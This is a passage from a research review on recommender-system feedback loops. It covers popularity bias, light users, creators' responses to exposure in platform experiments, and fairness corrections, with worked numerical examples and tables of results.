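These figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether light users were more likely to stay. Suppose that light users are 20% of a platform and that activity rises by 0.1% overall. Light users' activity could have risen by 0.5% while everyone else's stayed the same, or fallen by 0.3% while everyone else's rose by 0.2%. Under the departure mechanism, the platform would develop very differently in these two cases.

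A much larger change in quality gives a better idea of how sensitive people are to it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people would watch Netflix on 4% fewer days if it went back to matrix factorisation, its main method ten years ago. That is a modest response to losing a decade of improvements, and a weak response makes the loop more likely to be stable. But the estimate comes from a statistical model of all subscribers and covers how often they watch, not whether they cancel. Light users of a free service may leave more readily because they have paid nothing and have little history to lose.

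Anderson and colleagues found that light Spotify users with narrow listening were the most likely to leave, but this correlation does not show that poor recommendations drove them away. A direct test would randomly assign light users to better or worse recommendations and follow them long enough to see who left and who became a heavy user.

### Do people's choices become more alike?

The best-known evidence for this is a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). It had 100 users with fixed tastes, ten new items per round, and six recommenders. Four used ordinary methods: ranking by popularity, matrix factorisation, matching item attributes to users, and following users' social contacts. The other two were a random list and an ideal list, which ranked items by how much each user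 would really enjoy them.

Every user chose one item per round. The choice depended on how much the user expected to like the item and on its place in the list. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained after the first 10 rounds and again in each of the remaining 90. (The paper also gives the length of the simulation as 1,000 rounds, which doesn't match either schedule.)

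Chaney and colleagues measured similarity by pairing each user with the user the system considered most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people each chose ten items and five were the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under ideal recommendations.

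With one round of training, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more similar than ideal, and the effect grew with each cycle. Among randomly paired users, the popularity ranking made them most alike and matching by attributes made them least alike.

Matrix factorisation and matching by attributes made users' choices about equally similar, but matrix factorisation concentrated those choices on fewer items. A platform's exposure gaps could therefore stay stable while its users' choices converge, or the gaps could change while those choices stay about as similar as before.

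The experiment at the Canadian retailer gives some support from real shoppers, since the recommendation panels led similar people to the same products. But it lasted two weeks and didn't compare one training cycle with many.

Users' choices may converge without their tastes converging. Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed in their simulation, and Mansoury and colleagues likewise stressed that only the recorded profiles changed in theirs.

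Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, studied whether recommendations change attitudes. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music. Participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard many kinds of electronic music and the other heard only trance. The researchers measured attitudes before, during and four weeks after the listening period, and analysed the answers of the 94 people who took part regularly.

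The mixes made people slightly more open to electronic music, but the increase was no longer statistically significant a month later. Variety in the music made no significant difference to openness, but it did affect curiosity. After a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened a playlist of that day's tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group seemed to like the music slightly less.

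This suggests that a few weeks of recommendations can awaken interest without changing taste for long, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that narrow recommendations permanently limit people's tastes. The evidence is weak, though, because participants heard only about an hour of music in total, as part of a paid study, and years of daily use could have a different effect.

### Do recommendations become less useful?

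In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users whose choices became too similar to their neighbours' tended to benefit least from the recommendations, whichever recommender was used. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes suffer most, because matrix factorisation describes everyone with a few numbers that fit the majority best. The simulation does not show whether light users lose more than heavy ones, because every user chooses one item per round.

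The "loss" in the paper's results is the shortfall from an ideal recommender that no real system could match, so a user can have a loss and still be better off than with no recommendations.

The results also depend on the simulation's choice rule, under which a user chooses the item in tenth place only if it is more than six times as appealing as the one in first place. The simulated users know almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they often take a worse one because it is higher on the list. Real people may behave this way if they don't scroll down, but less so if they search for what they want. On the other hand, the simulation does not count variety as a benefit, so it may understate the harm of very similar choices.

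Experimental evidence from Netflix is more encouraging. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at the company, analysed a test with 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the pre-test recommender, and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. The second group watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more different titles. These gains did not fade during the test.

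The improvements also moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles. A standard measure of concentration (the sum of each title's squared share) fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Moderately popular titles gained most from the shift, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little.

This shows that a mature recommender can keep getting better and less concentrated at the same time. It cannot measure the harm from the feedback loop, because both groups used a system that had learned from years of reactions to its own recommendations. More viewing also doesn't prove that people were more satisfied. Subscribers finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because people tried titles they would otherwise have skipped.

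### Losing sight of niche tastes

A recommender can match the average popularity of the items someone likes while missing the kinds of items they like. Suppose a listener plays five famous songs with 990 fans each and five obscure ones with 10 fans each, for an average of 500. Ten recommended songs with 500 fans each would have a popularity lift of 0, although the listener has shown no interest in songs of middling popularity.

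In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) compare the popularity distribution of the items in a person's history with that of their recommendations. They reject a common measure that sorts items into popular, medium and unpopular, because it can give the same score to a list that is too mainstream and one that is too obscure. It also misses differences within each category.

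SPREE, a method for closing the gap, works on recommenders that predict the next item from a sequence of past ones. It finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to popularity, then shifts each user's numbers along it by an amount that depends on their taste. As a result, people who like hits get more of them and people who prefer obscure music get fewer, without any retraining of the model. In offline tests on several datasets, SPREE brought recommendations closer to users' tastes while largely preserving accuracy.

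However, nobody used these recommendations, and the method treats a person's history as their taste, which is risky if earlier recommendations shaped that history. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this risk in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, a study that gave 40 Spotify users three personalised lists of 25 songs and asked them to choose five songs from each for their own playlists. One list came from an ordinary form of matrix factorisation, another matched the mix of popular and unpopular songs in the listener's profile, and the third prioritised tail songs, defined as the least popular songs that together receive 20% of plays.

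| List | Share of tail songs |
|---|---|
| Listener's own profile | 36% |
| Ordinary recommendations | 0% |
| Matched to the listener's profile | 28% |
| Priority for tail songs | 81% |

The ordinary recommender recommended no tail songs, although they made up over a third of the average profile. When people chose their five songs, their choices were more popular if the list was more popular. If a platform retrained on those choices, the same person would appear to have mainstream taste after the ordinary list and niche taste after the third list. The study covered one session without repeated updates, but it shows with real people how a niche taste can start to disappear from the data.

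Participants were about equally satisfied with all three lists. The list of mostly tail songs seemed worse because it was less familiar, but better because it gave people more of a feeling of discovery. With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. The task also favoured unfamiliar music, because people were looking for new songs to add to a playlist. Someone who wants background music for cooking may prefer familiar songs, and dealing with unwanted novelty could become a burden over time.

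The profiles were partly artificial. Spotify supplied only each person's 50 most-played songs, so the researchers used Spotify's own recommendations to extend the profiles to about 1,100 songs on average.

### Are light users happy with popular items?

None of the 40 participants counted as a mainstream listener, so the study provides little evidence about people who prefer hits. Many light users may prefer hits. In the study of restaurants and shops covered earlier, the lightest users had, if anything, slightly more mainstream tastes than heavy users.

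A simple model from Aridor and colleagues helps show who would lose. The system tries to identify each person's favourite title and recommends the most popular one if it fails. Suppose it serves 100 light users, of whom 60 like the hit best, 30 prefer a moderately popular title and 10 prefer a niche one. If it identifies the favourites of half of the 30 and one of the 10, it recommends the hit to the other 15 and the other nine, who would have preferred something else.

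The hit then appears on 84 lists, although only 60 people prefer it, which is popularity bias by the measures in earlier sections. Yet 76 people get their favourite title, and the 60 who like the hit would gain nothing from a better algorithm. All the harm falls on the other 24. If the system improved enough to identify 70% of the people with moderately popular tastes, 6 more people would get their favourite. If it doubled its success with niche tastes, only 1 more would. An engineer who wants to raise the average would therefore work on the moderately popular titles, which is consistent with where the gains went at Netflix.

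"Light users" is probably too broad a category for judging harm. Some light users are well served by popular items and have little reason to leave. For those with niche tastes, the system has little evidence to work from, and the popular items it falls back on don't suit them. This group made up about a quarter of all users in the data that Liu and colleagues studied, but retention figures for light users as a whole could look healthy even while this group was leaving.

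## What happens over time to creators who get little exposure?

Several models predict that creators who get too little exposure stop producing, and that the people who liked their work lose access to it. Other models predict that the creators who stay converge on the same mainstream topics. Experiments at Facebook, at LinkedIn and on short-video platforms show that creators respond to attention. But most of the responses are small and the tests were short, so there is little direct evidence about which creators eventually stop producing.

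### How a good recommendation can drive a creator away

A recommender can lose creators even if it makes no mistakes about what people like. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates this with three creators and 210 viewers who each see one item. The table gives the relevance of each creator's work to each group of viewers, from 0 to 1.

| Viewers | Mainstream creator | Niche creator | Weak creator |
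|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The best choice for today is obvious. Groups 1 and 2 see the mainstream creator, group 3 sees the niche creator, and everybody gets an item with a relevance of 0.9, for a total of 189. But the mainstream creator then has 95% of the exposure, the niche creator 4.8% and the weak creator none. In the example, a creator's chance of staying on the platform is

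1 / (1 + e^(−100 × (share of exposure − 0.10)))

A creator's chance of staying rises sharply at around 10% of the exposure. A creator with 8% has a 12% chance of staying, and one with 12% has an 88% chance. The niche creator's chance is about 0.5%. Once that creator leaves, the best item left for group 3 has a relevance of 0.2. The total falls only about 4%, from 189 to 182, so a company that tracked only the total would hardly notice that the ten people in group 3 had lost almost everything they came for.

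One remedy is to guarantee every creator the same minimum exposure. Another, which De Pasquale and colleagues prefer for this example, is to guarantee exposure in proportion to demand. A creator's demand is their relevance added up over all viewers (182 for the mainstream creator, 59 for the niche creator and 1 for the weak one). The next table compares a minimum of 30 viewers per creator with a minimum of half of each creator's demand.

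| Rule | Viewers shown the mainstream, niche and weak creators | Niche creator's chance of staying | Weak creator's chance of staying | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 10, 0 | 0.5% | About 0 | 189, then 182 |
| At least 30 viewers each | 150, 30, 30 | 99% | 99% | 152 |
| At least half of demand | 180, 29.5, 0.5 | 98% | About 0 | 179 |

Both rules keep the niche creator. The flat minimum also keeps the weak creator by showing 30 people something that doesn't interest them, which accounts for 27 of the 37 points lost under that rule.

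The better rule still leaves the total at 179, slightly below the 182 it would reach if the platform let the niche creator go. The platform has to apply the rule in every round, because the creator would leave if it stopped. Group 3 gains 7 points from the rule and the other viewers lose about 10. Viewers as a whole are slightly worse off in this example, so the reason to protect the niche creator is that the ten people in group 3 would otherwise be badly served. With 15 members, group 3 would lose 10.5 points if the creator left, and the other viewers would lose only about 7.5 if the creator stayed, so the rule would raise the total. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's performance over time, and whether it does depends on numbers such as the size of the group.

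It can make sense to keep a creator whom few people want, because that creator may be the only one who presents a certain viewpoint, or may improve with an audience. A rule based on current demand would remove both kinds of creator.

In an earlier, similar model, Mladenov and colleagues (2020) studied creators who may leave if engagement with their content falls below a threshold, according to Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*. Mladenov and colleagues treat recommendation as a matching problem and look for the matches that give users the greatest total benefit, given that creators may leave.

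### Creators who post only if someone responds

The same logic applies to creators who stay but post less. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, describe an example with two viewers, two creators and two periods. The first creator posts only once, whatever happens, while the second posts again only if somebody responds to the first post.

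Suppose both viewers would rate the first creator's post 0.8 and any post by the second creator 0.5, and that enjoyment in the second period counts for 90% as much as enjoyment in the first. If both viewers see the better post, the total is 1.6 and there is nothing to show them in the second period. If one of them sees the second creator's post, the first period yields only 1.3, but the second creator then posts again. Both viewers see the new post, which raises the total to 1.3 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.2 and also benefits the viewer who never saw the second creator's first post.

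This is an argument for giving exposure to the creators who respond to it most, who are not necessarily those who have the least. This approach doesn't help creators who would post anyway or those who would quit anyway.

### How competition changes what creators make

Creators can also adapt. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, analyse this as a game in which each creator chooses what to make in order to get as much exposure as possible. As in matrix factorisation, viewers and items are vectors, and an item's score is their dot product. Every item vector has a length of 1, so that creators cannot raise their scores just by making the numbers bigger. The chance that viewer c sees creator i's item is

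e^(score(c, i) / τ) / Σ e^(score(c, j) / τ)

where the sum covers all creators. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much randomness there is. When τ is close to zero, the item with the highest score gets nearly all the exposure, and when τ is large, all items get similar amounts.

Suppose half of the viewers like comedy, represented by the vector (1, 0), and half like drama, represented by (0, 1). Four creators all make comedy-dramas, represented by (0.71, 0.71). Each scores 0.71 with everyone and gets 25% of the exposure. If one creator switches to pure comedy, they score 1 with comedy fans and 0 with drama fans.

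| Temperature | Specialist's share among comedy fans | Specialist's share among drama fans | Specialist's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | Almost 0% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |

Creators gain exposure by specialising when recommendations have little randomness, and lose exposure when they have a lot. Hron and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough randomness, creators who all make content for the average viewer have almost nothing to gain by changing. Their experiments on MovieLens and Last.fm data also found that the variety of what creators make depends strongly on the amount of randomness.

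Showing people some items at random is a common way to help creators whom the system would otherwise ignore. If creators adapt as Hron and colleagues' model assumes, heavy randomness would spread exposure more evenly but reward everyone for making similar things. But the model also assumes that creators know exactly what viewers want and how the system scores their work, that they fully control their item vectors, and that the recommender never changes. Hron and colleagues regard full control over item vectors as the least realistic of these assumptions.

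In Yao and colleagues' model, creators are much less well informed. They make small changes at random and keep the ones that increase their reward. One simulation has five creators and five viewers, one with average tastes and four with more unusual tastes that differ from each other. Each creator could serve a different viewer, but two settle on the average viewer, two serve one of the others each, and the fifth stays between the remaining two and satisfies neither. A creator moving from the average viewer toward an unserved one would first lose some of the average viewer's attention, so no small step seems worthwhile. When the platform halves the reward for reaching the average viewer, the creators spread out.

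Yao and colleagues turn this into a general method. The platform gives each group of viewers a weight and regularly updates it:

new weight = old weight × e^(−α × the group's satisfaction)

If α is 0.5 and two groups have satisfaction scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the less satisfied group counts 2.7 times as much as the other after five updates. Creators who serve the less satisfied group then earn more or reach more people. In simulations on MovieLens data, this method raised users' total satisfaction, but the simulated creators followed the rule the method was designed for.

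### Why boosting some creators is hard to test

To find out how real creators respond to exposure, a platform has to change it, and it cannot do that for some creators without affecting others. Suppose 100 creators get 100 views a day each, and the platform boosts a random 50 of them to 120 views. If total views are fixed, the other 50 fall to 80. If creators post 1% more for every 10% increase in views, and 1% less for every 10% decrease, the boosted creators will post about 4% more than the others, but total posting will not change. The 4% gap could mislead the platform into concluding that boosting everyone would increase posting by 4%, when it can't boost everyone.

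Hron and colleagues add that creators take time to adapt, so a short test can miss the response even if the comparison is fair.

Platforms have three main ways around the first problem. They can boost so few creators that the others lose almost no views. If only two of the 100 creators go up to 120 views, the other 98 lose about 0.4 views each. This method shows how a creator responds to more attention, but not what would happen if the platform changed its rules for everybody. A platform can also change the feeds of one creator's contacts and measure only that creator. Or it can split creators and viewers into separate groups, so that viewers see only the creators in their own group.

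Under any design, redistributing exposure raises total activity only if the creators who gain it respond more strongly than those who lose it.

### What happened when platforms raised exposure

Lada and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, used the first approach. They showed the posts of a random 2% of creators to more of their followers and compared these creators with another random 2%. The boosted creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and posted 0.19% more, or about one additional post for every 500. When the researchers divided creators by the trait that best predicted a response, the less responsive group posted 0.11% more (± 0.17), which is compatible with no effect, and the more responsive group posted 1.5% more (± 1.1).

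LinkedIn aimed its boost at people who expected little response, which makes it a more direct test of helping neglected creators. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a feed that scores each post as

α × value to the viewer + (1 − α) × chance that the viewer responds × value of a response to the creator

LinkedIn's earlier rule, which the company described in 2018, set the last term to e^(−expected responses). A response counts as 1 for a creator expected to get none, 0.37 for one expected to get one, and less than 0.01 for one expected to get five. The rule therefore moves responses from popular creators to ignored ones.

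To test the new rule, LinkedIn picked a group of members, used the rule to rank every post in their connections' feeds, and counted only what the chosen members did. The chosen members therefore faced roughly the competition they would face after a full launch. The number of creators who kept posting from one week to the next rose by 5.26%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the rule had no effect. LinkedIn had set α so that measures of viewers' activity stayed about the same.

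Tu and colleagues then replaced the rule with a model of how much each member's chance of posting rises with additional responses. This raised the number of retained creators by another 3.5%, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.19), so the 5.26% increase came from the simple rule. In the model's estimates, people who visited only monthly were more sensitive to responses than daily visitors, and people who had not contributed for four weeks were more sensitive than those who had. These estimates come from ordinary logs, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that people who get many responses may have been keener to begin with.

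The video platform Kwai went further by choosing viewers for each new video, rather than videos for each viewer. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looks for 200 people to show each new video to. It gives more weight to the chance of a like or comment than to watch time, which the creator can't see. Because only about 30% of Kwai's users visit on a given day, the system also predicts who will visit, which raised the share of chosen viewers who actually came from 49% to 82%.

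Kwai tested a system that controlled 2% of all exposure. The test split both creators and viewers, and compared the system with a baseline that already gave some priority to new videos with few views. Over five successive versions, the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views rose by about 26%, assuming the gains from each version compound. The system supplied at most 200 of each video's views, so the ordinary recommender must have supplied the rest. A feedback loop that leaves some videos with little data can therefore help them once they have a first audience.

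The number of creators posting each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days. Chen and colleagues report that viewers' activity and watch time did not fall. They do not report which videos lost views.

Exposure on Kwai is also scarce. Creators upload over 4 million videos a day, so giving each one 200 viewers would take 800 million views. The system shows each viewer at most ten such videos, so this would require 80 million viewers a day and about 270 million users in total. Chen and colleagues say only that Kwai has more than 100 million users, so many videos may have got fewer than 200 viewers.

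Yao and colleagues tested their weights for three weeks on another large, unnamed short-video platform. The test did not change what creators earned. The platform normally considered only the 1% of new videos with the highest predicted relevance to each viewer. In the test, it considered more new videos for groups of viewers whose satisfaction had dropped, up to the top 90% for the groups with the highest weights. Each half of the test included 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its viewers.

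Viewers liked 1.13% more of the videos they saw and watched 0.71% more topics. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. For the larger creators, the effect was −0.2% in the first week, 0.24% in the second and 0.48% in the third, so three weeks may have been too short to show the full effect. Yao and colleagues take the viewers' gains as a sign that creators began to make more for niche groups, but the new matching could have produced those gains even if creators had not changed what they made.

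| Platform | Who got more exposure | Result for creators |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | A random 2% of creators | 0.19% more posts |
| LinkedIn | Creators who expected few responses | 5.26% more creators kept posting |
| Kwai | New videos | 2.9% more creators posting per day after 21 days |
| Unnamed video platform | New videos, among less satisfied viewers | 0.17% more active creators with over 1,000 followers, 0.06% more of the rest |

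The results differ partly because the tests measured different things. Facebook counted posts, most of which probably came from people who post often and would have posted anyway. LinkedIn and Kwai counted people, so one person who keeps posting instead of giving up affects the count as much as a prolific creator does. LinkedIn and Kwai also directed exposure where it was scarce. If the first few responses matter most, as LinkedIn's data suggest, much of a boost spread at random over creators of all sizes will be wasted.

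Giving new videos exposure does not automatically help small creators. On the unnamed platform, larger creators responded more, so the gap in activity between the two groups grew slightly.

*Producer Engagement* found that boosting randomly chosen users on a platform made them spend more time there, which matters to a company that sells advertising. It also cautions that simple comparisons of this kind have fundamental drawbacks in two-sided markets.

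### What it costs to split creators and viewers

Splitting both viewers and creators into separate groups prevents boosted creators from taking views from the comparison group. But it also leaves each viewer with fewer creators to choose from, which changes what the test measures. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured the effect of this smaller choice on a short-video platform by running a test with no treatment. One group of 10% of viewers could see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators. A second group of the same size could see such posts from only 10% of creators. A third group had 2% of viewers and 2% of creators.

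| Measure, compared with the first group | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Posts watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

These losses apply only to new and little-known posts, and effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large. In the second group, viewing of established posts rose slightly. But most tests of how to help neglected creators involve new and little-known posts.

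The explanation is that people watch the best match the system can find, and the best of a small pool is usually worse than the best of a large one. Many people would expect the problem to disappear on a big platform, where even 10% of the catalogue is enormous. Shen and colleagues prove that this depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. If they are very rare, so that quality falls off exponentially, the loss from keeping a fraction p of n candidates is roughly

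ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.58)

Keeping a seventh of the candidates then costs 26% when there are 1,000 of them and 14% when there are a million. If exceptional matches are more common (a heavy tail), the loss is

1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. This formula does not contain n, so a bigger platform gets no relief. With the α of 9.2 that fits the data on finished posts, keeping a seventh of the candidates costs 19% on a platform of any size.

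Shen and colleagues fitted α to that result, so the match is not evidence for the formula. Their separate checks gave mixed results. For the smallest group, the formula predicted a 32% loss of finished posts, but the actual loss was 42%. In another experiment, the platform hid a random 10% of the whole catalogue from each viewer. The formula predicted a 1.1% drop in finished posts, and the measured drop was 0.9% (± 0.7), which is consistent with the formula but could also fit others.

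In an ordinary test, both halves have the same small pool, so most of the loss cancels out. But the result still applies to a platform with poorer matches than the real one. The unnamed video platform's test, with 3% of creators in each half, was close in size to the smallest group here. With few good new videos in the pool, relaxing a strict relevance threshold may help viewers either more or less than it would with the full catalogue.

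Larger groups would solve this, but Shen and colleagues calculate that to keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, each half of a test would need 47% of all creators and viewers, which leaves no room for a second test. For finished posts, no split would keep the loss below 5%.

### When exposure falls

In the same study, Shen and colleagues unintentionally tested what happens to creators who lose exposure. They compared creators whose new posts could reach only a small, separate audience with creators whose posts could reach 70% of viewers. In the group with 10% of creators and 10% of viewers, creators received 32.1% less viewing time on their new and little-known posts and submitted 2.4% fewer posts. In the group with 2% of each, they received 46.3% less viewing time on those posts and submitted 3.6% fewer. Both declines are statistically significant.

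This is a modest response to losing almost half of an audience, and much less abrupt than in the three-creator example, where a creator whose share of exposure fell by 46.3%, from 15% to about 8%, would go from a 99% chance of staying to about 13%. The two could still be compatible, because the average would be the same if 3.6% of creators had stopped posting and everyone else had carried on as before, provided those who stopped had posted as often as the others. Platforms could show whether this happened by reporting how many creators stopped and how much exposure those creators had before the test.

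Creators seem to have reacted more strongly to losing viewing time than Facebook's creators did to gaining likes. Posting fell by about 0.08% for each 1% of viewing time lost, but rose by only 0.007% for each 1% of additional likes on Facebook. People may mind losing an audience more than they enjoy gaining one. But viewing time and likes are different measures, and the two platforms have different kinds of creators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

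### Income, trends and friends

Some creators have a strong financial reason to care about exposure. Hron and colleagues note that YouTube pays creators roughly in proportion to their views, that most earn little, and that a few popular channels attract most of the traffic. For most creators, a modest rise in views would hardly change a video's income. Attention from other people may matter more, which would fit LinkedIn's finding that the first responses have the most effect.

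Creators' public comments mostly concern what the system rewards. Hron and colleagues cite press reports that in 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, warned about a Facebook update that had begun to boost junk and divisive content. In Poland, the same update led to more negative political messages. This is the kind of adaptation that the exposure games describe, although Peretti ran a large publisher and his complaint is little evidence about small ones. Yao and colleagues cite research in which creators tended to chase trends, including a 2015 interview study of YouTubers. Its subjects were popular, so the interviews cannot show why other creators stopped.

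Some platforms are still changing how much exposure ordinary accounts get. In July 2026, the social network X began to show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", the followers they follow back. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, quotes the head of product, Nikita Bier, who said that the ranking had not taken mutual follows into account. As a result, friends appeared less often in people's replies, which had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* reports that the change also applies to replies.

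The change should help small accounts followed mostly by friends, because it gives them a dependable first audience. It does little for newcomers with no followers yet, and it may favour well-connected accounts, as the feed with followed accounts did in Morini and colleagues' simulation.

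## Do corrections that narrow the gap keep working after later updates?

In simulations, most corrections limit the gap between popular and unpopular items for as long as the platform keeps applying them. But clicks, followers and connections can keep growing more unequal even while the exposure figures look fair. Corrections can also harm some users more than others.

### Re-ranking a finished list

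Re-ranking leaves the model alone and changes the order of its output. xQuAD, a method from web search that *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* adapted to popularity bias, starts with a user's top 100 items and builds a new list of ten, one place at a time. For each place, it chooses the item with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × predicted interest + λ × bonus

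where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the binary version, the bonus for a tail item is the share of tail items in the user's history, and it drops to zero once the new list contains a tail item. The same rule applies to head items.

Suppose head items make up 60% of a user's history and tail items 40%, and λ is 0.5. The top five candidates then get these values:

| Item | Group | Predicted interest | Value for 1st place | Value for 2nd place | Value for 3rd place |
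|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Head | 0.9 | **0.75** | – | – |
| B | Head | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| C | Head | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | Tail | 0.6 | 0.50 | **0.50** | – |
| E | Tail | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The list becomes A, D, B instead of A, B, C. The binary version gives no bonus for a second tail item. A smooth version shrinks the bonus gradually as a group's share of the list grows, so it can add several tail items.

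In tests on MovieLens 1M and Epinions, almost no tail items appeared without a correction. Getting at least 15% of tail items onto at least one user's list lowered nDCG by 0.2% on MovieLens and by 10% on Epinions, where the data are sparser and good tail matches are harder to find. The researchers removed users and items with fewer than 20 ratings, so the results do not cover the lightest users or the least-known items.

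Popularity calibration tries to give each user the same mix of popular and unpopular items as their history. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, sort items into popularity bins and measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a bin's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. If the history is 60% head items and 40% tail items, a list of nine head items and one tail item scores 0.31, and a list of six head items and four tail items scores 0. The re-ranker balances this mismatch against predicted interest, using a weight between 0 and 1.

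Like SPREE, both methods infer a user's taste from their history, so their corrections can weaken over time. Suppose a user has chosen 100 items, 40 of them from the tail, and then chooses 50 more from lists that are only 10% tail. If 5 of those 50 are tail items, the tail's share of the history falls from 40% to 30%, and the next correction aims for a smaller share of tail items.

### Dividing scores by popularity

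A platform can also adjust the scores before it ranks the items. Zhu and colleagues, in the simulation that compared recommendations with and without the feedback loop, used the formula

adjusted score = predicted score / clicks^α

where a higher α gives a stronger correction. Suppose film A has a predicted score of 0.9 and 400 clicks, and film B has 0.6 and 25 clicks. If α is 0.1, the adjusted scores are 0.49 and 0.43, and A still ranks first. If α is 0.2, they are 0.27 and 0.32, and B overtakes it.

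With a fixed α, popularity bias stayed below its uncorrected level but kept rising throughout the simulation. When Zhu and colleagues instead raised α steadily from zero, bias increased at first, then fell, and ended lower than with the fixed α. They attribute the rising bias to the click log becoming fuller and more uneven as the system runs, which strengthens the model's bias toward popular items. A correction that is strong enough at first may therefore become too weak later.

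A platform could not raise α indefinitely. At an α of 1, film A would need 16 times the predicted score of film B to rank above it, so popularity would matter more than taste. Bias also falls again once there is enough data, as the earlier test of data density showed. Setting α according to the measured bias would probably be safer than raising it on a schedule.

They also used the recommendations that people ignored. Suppose the model gives a film a 50% chance of appealing to a user, and the film appears in third place, where users look half the time. Of 100 such users, 50 would like the film and 25 of those would notice it and click. Of the 75 who don't click, 25 would like it, so the estimate for a user who didn't click falls from 50% to 33%. This adjustment mostly lowers the scores of popular items that the system keeps showing to the wrong people.

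The published formula is correct after one ignored recommendation but overcorrects after more. After two, it gives 11% instead of 20%, and after three, it gives a negative number instead of 11%. The formula treats the missing clicks as unrelated, although a user who dislikes the film will never click on it. Even so, the correction reduced bias in the simulation and produced more clicks than the uncorrected model. Combining it with a rising α produced significantly more clicks than the rising α alone, with about the same bias.

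### Corrections that respond to past exposure

A controller measures the accumulated exposure gap and adjusts the next lists to close it. Suppose tail items should have received an exposure of 50 by now but have received only 40. A simple controller might add 0.01 to every tail item's score for each unit of the shortfall, raising each score by 0.1. The bonus disappears when tail items catch up and returns if they fall behind again.

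Morik, Singh and colleagues introduced FairCo, a controller of this general kind, in 2020. According to *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022), it makes the lists as useful as possible while limiting the unfairness that groups accumulate, and it adapts as more data arrive.

Another option is reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which recommendations bring the highest total reward over many steps. Ge and colleagues (2021) used it to pursue long-term fairness. The method by Xia and colleagues that steers users gradually towards tail items shows how the rewards can work. Besides a reward for accuracy, the system gets a fairness reward for each recommended item:

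−ln(share of users who responded positively to the item)

This is 0.7 for an item that half of all users liked and 4.6 for an item that 1% liked. The system evaluates its strategy on the sum of both rewards over several steps, so it can make a slightly worse recommendation now if that improves later results. FairAgent, covered earlier, learns from a similar reward for showing new items.

These methods suit a changing system better than a fixed rule does, but Akpinar and colleagues point out that they are hard to evaluate on logs collected while another system was running.

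*Performative Debias with Fair-exposure Optimization Driven by Strategic Agents in Recommender Systems* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that re-ranking may not make tail items more appealing in the long run. In its method, creators change their items after every training round to suit the users' latest vectors, and the system trains those vectors for both accuracy and fairness. The fairness measure is questionable because it rewards lists whose items differ widely in relevance, on the assumption that the less relevant ones are tail items, when they could also be popular items that don't suit the user.

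### Equal exposure and a growing gap

Akpinar and colleagues simulated a social network's "people you may know" feature, in which members both receive recommendations and appear in them. The network had 1,000 members, 65% in a majority group and 35% in a minority group, and each recommendation list contained 20 people. At the start, majority members had 30% more connections on average, about 34 versus 26. After 2,500 steps without a correction, this difference had grown to 60%.

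The researchers tested two corrections. Exposure parity gives both groups the same average exposure per member. Utility parity does the same after weighting exposure by the chance that the viewer connects.

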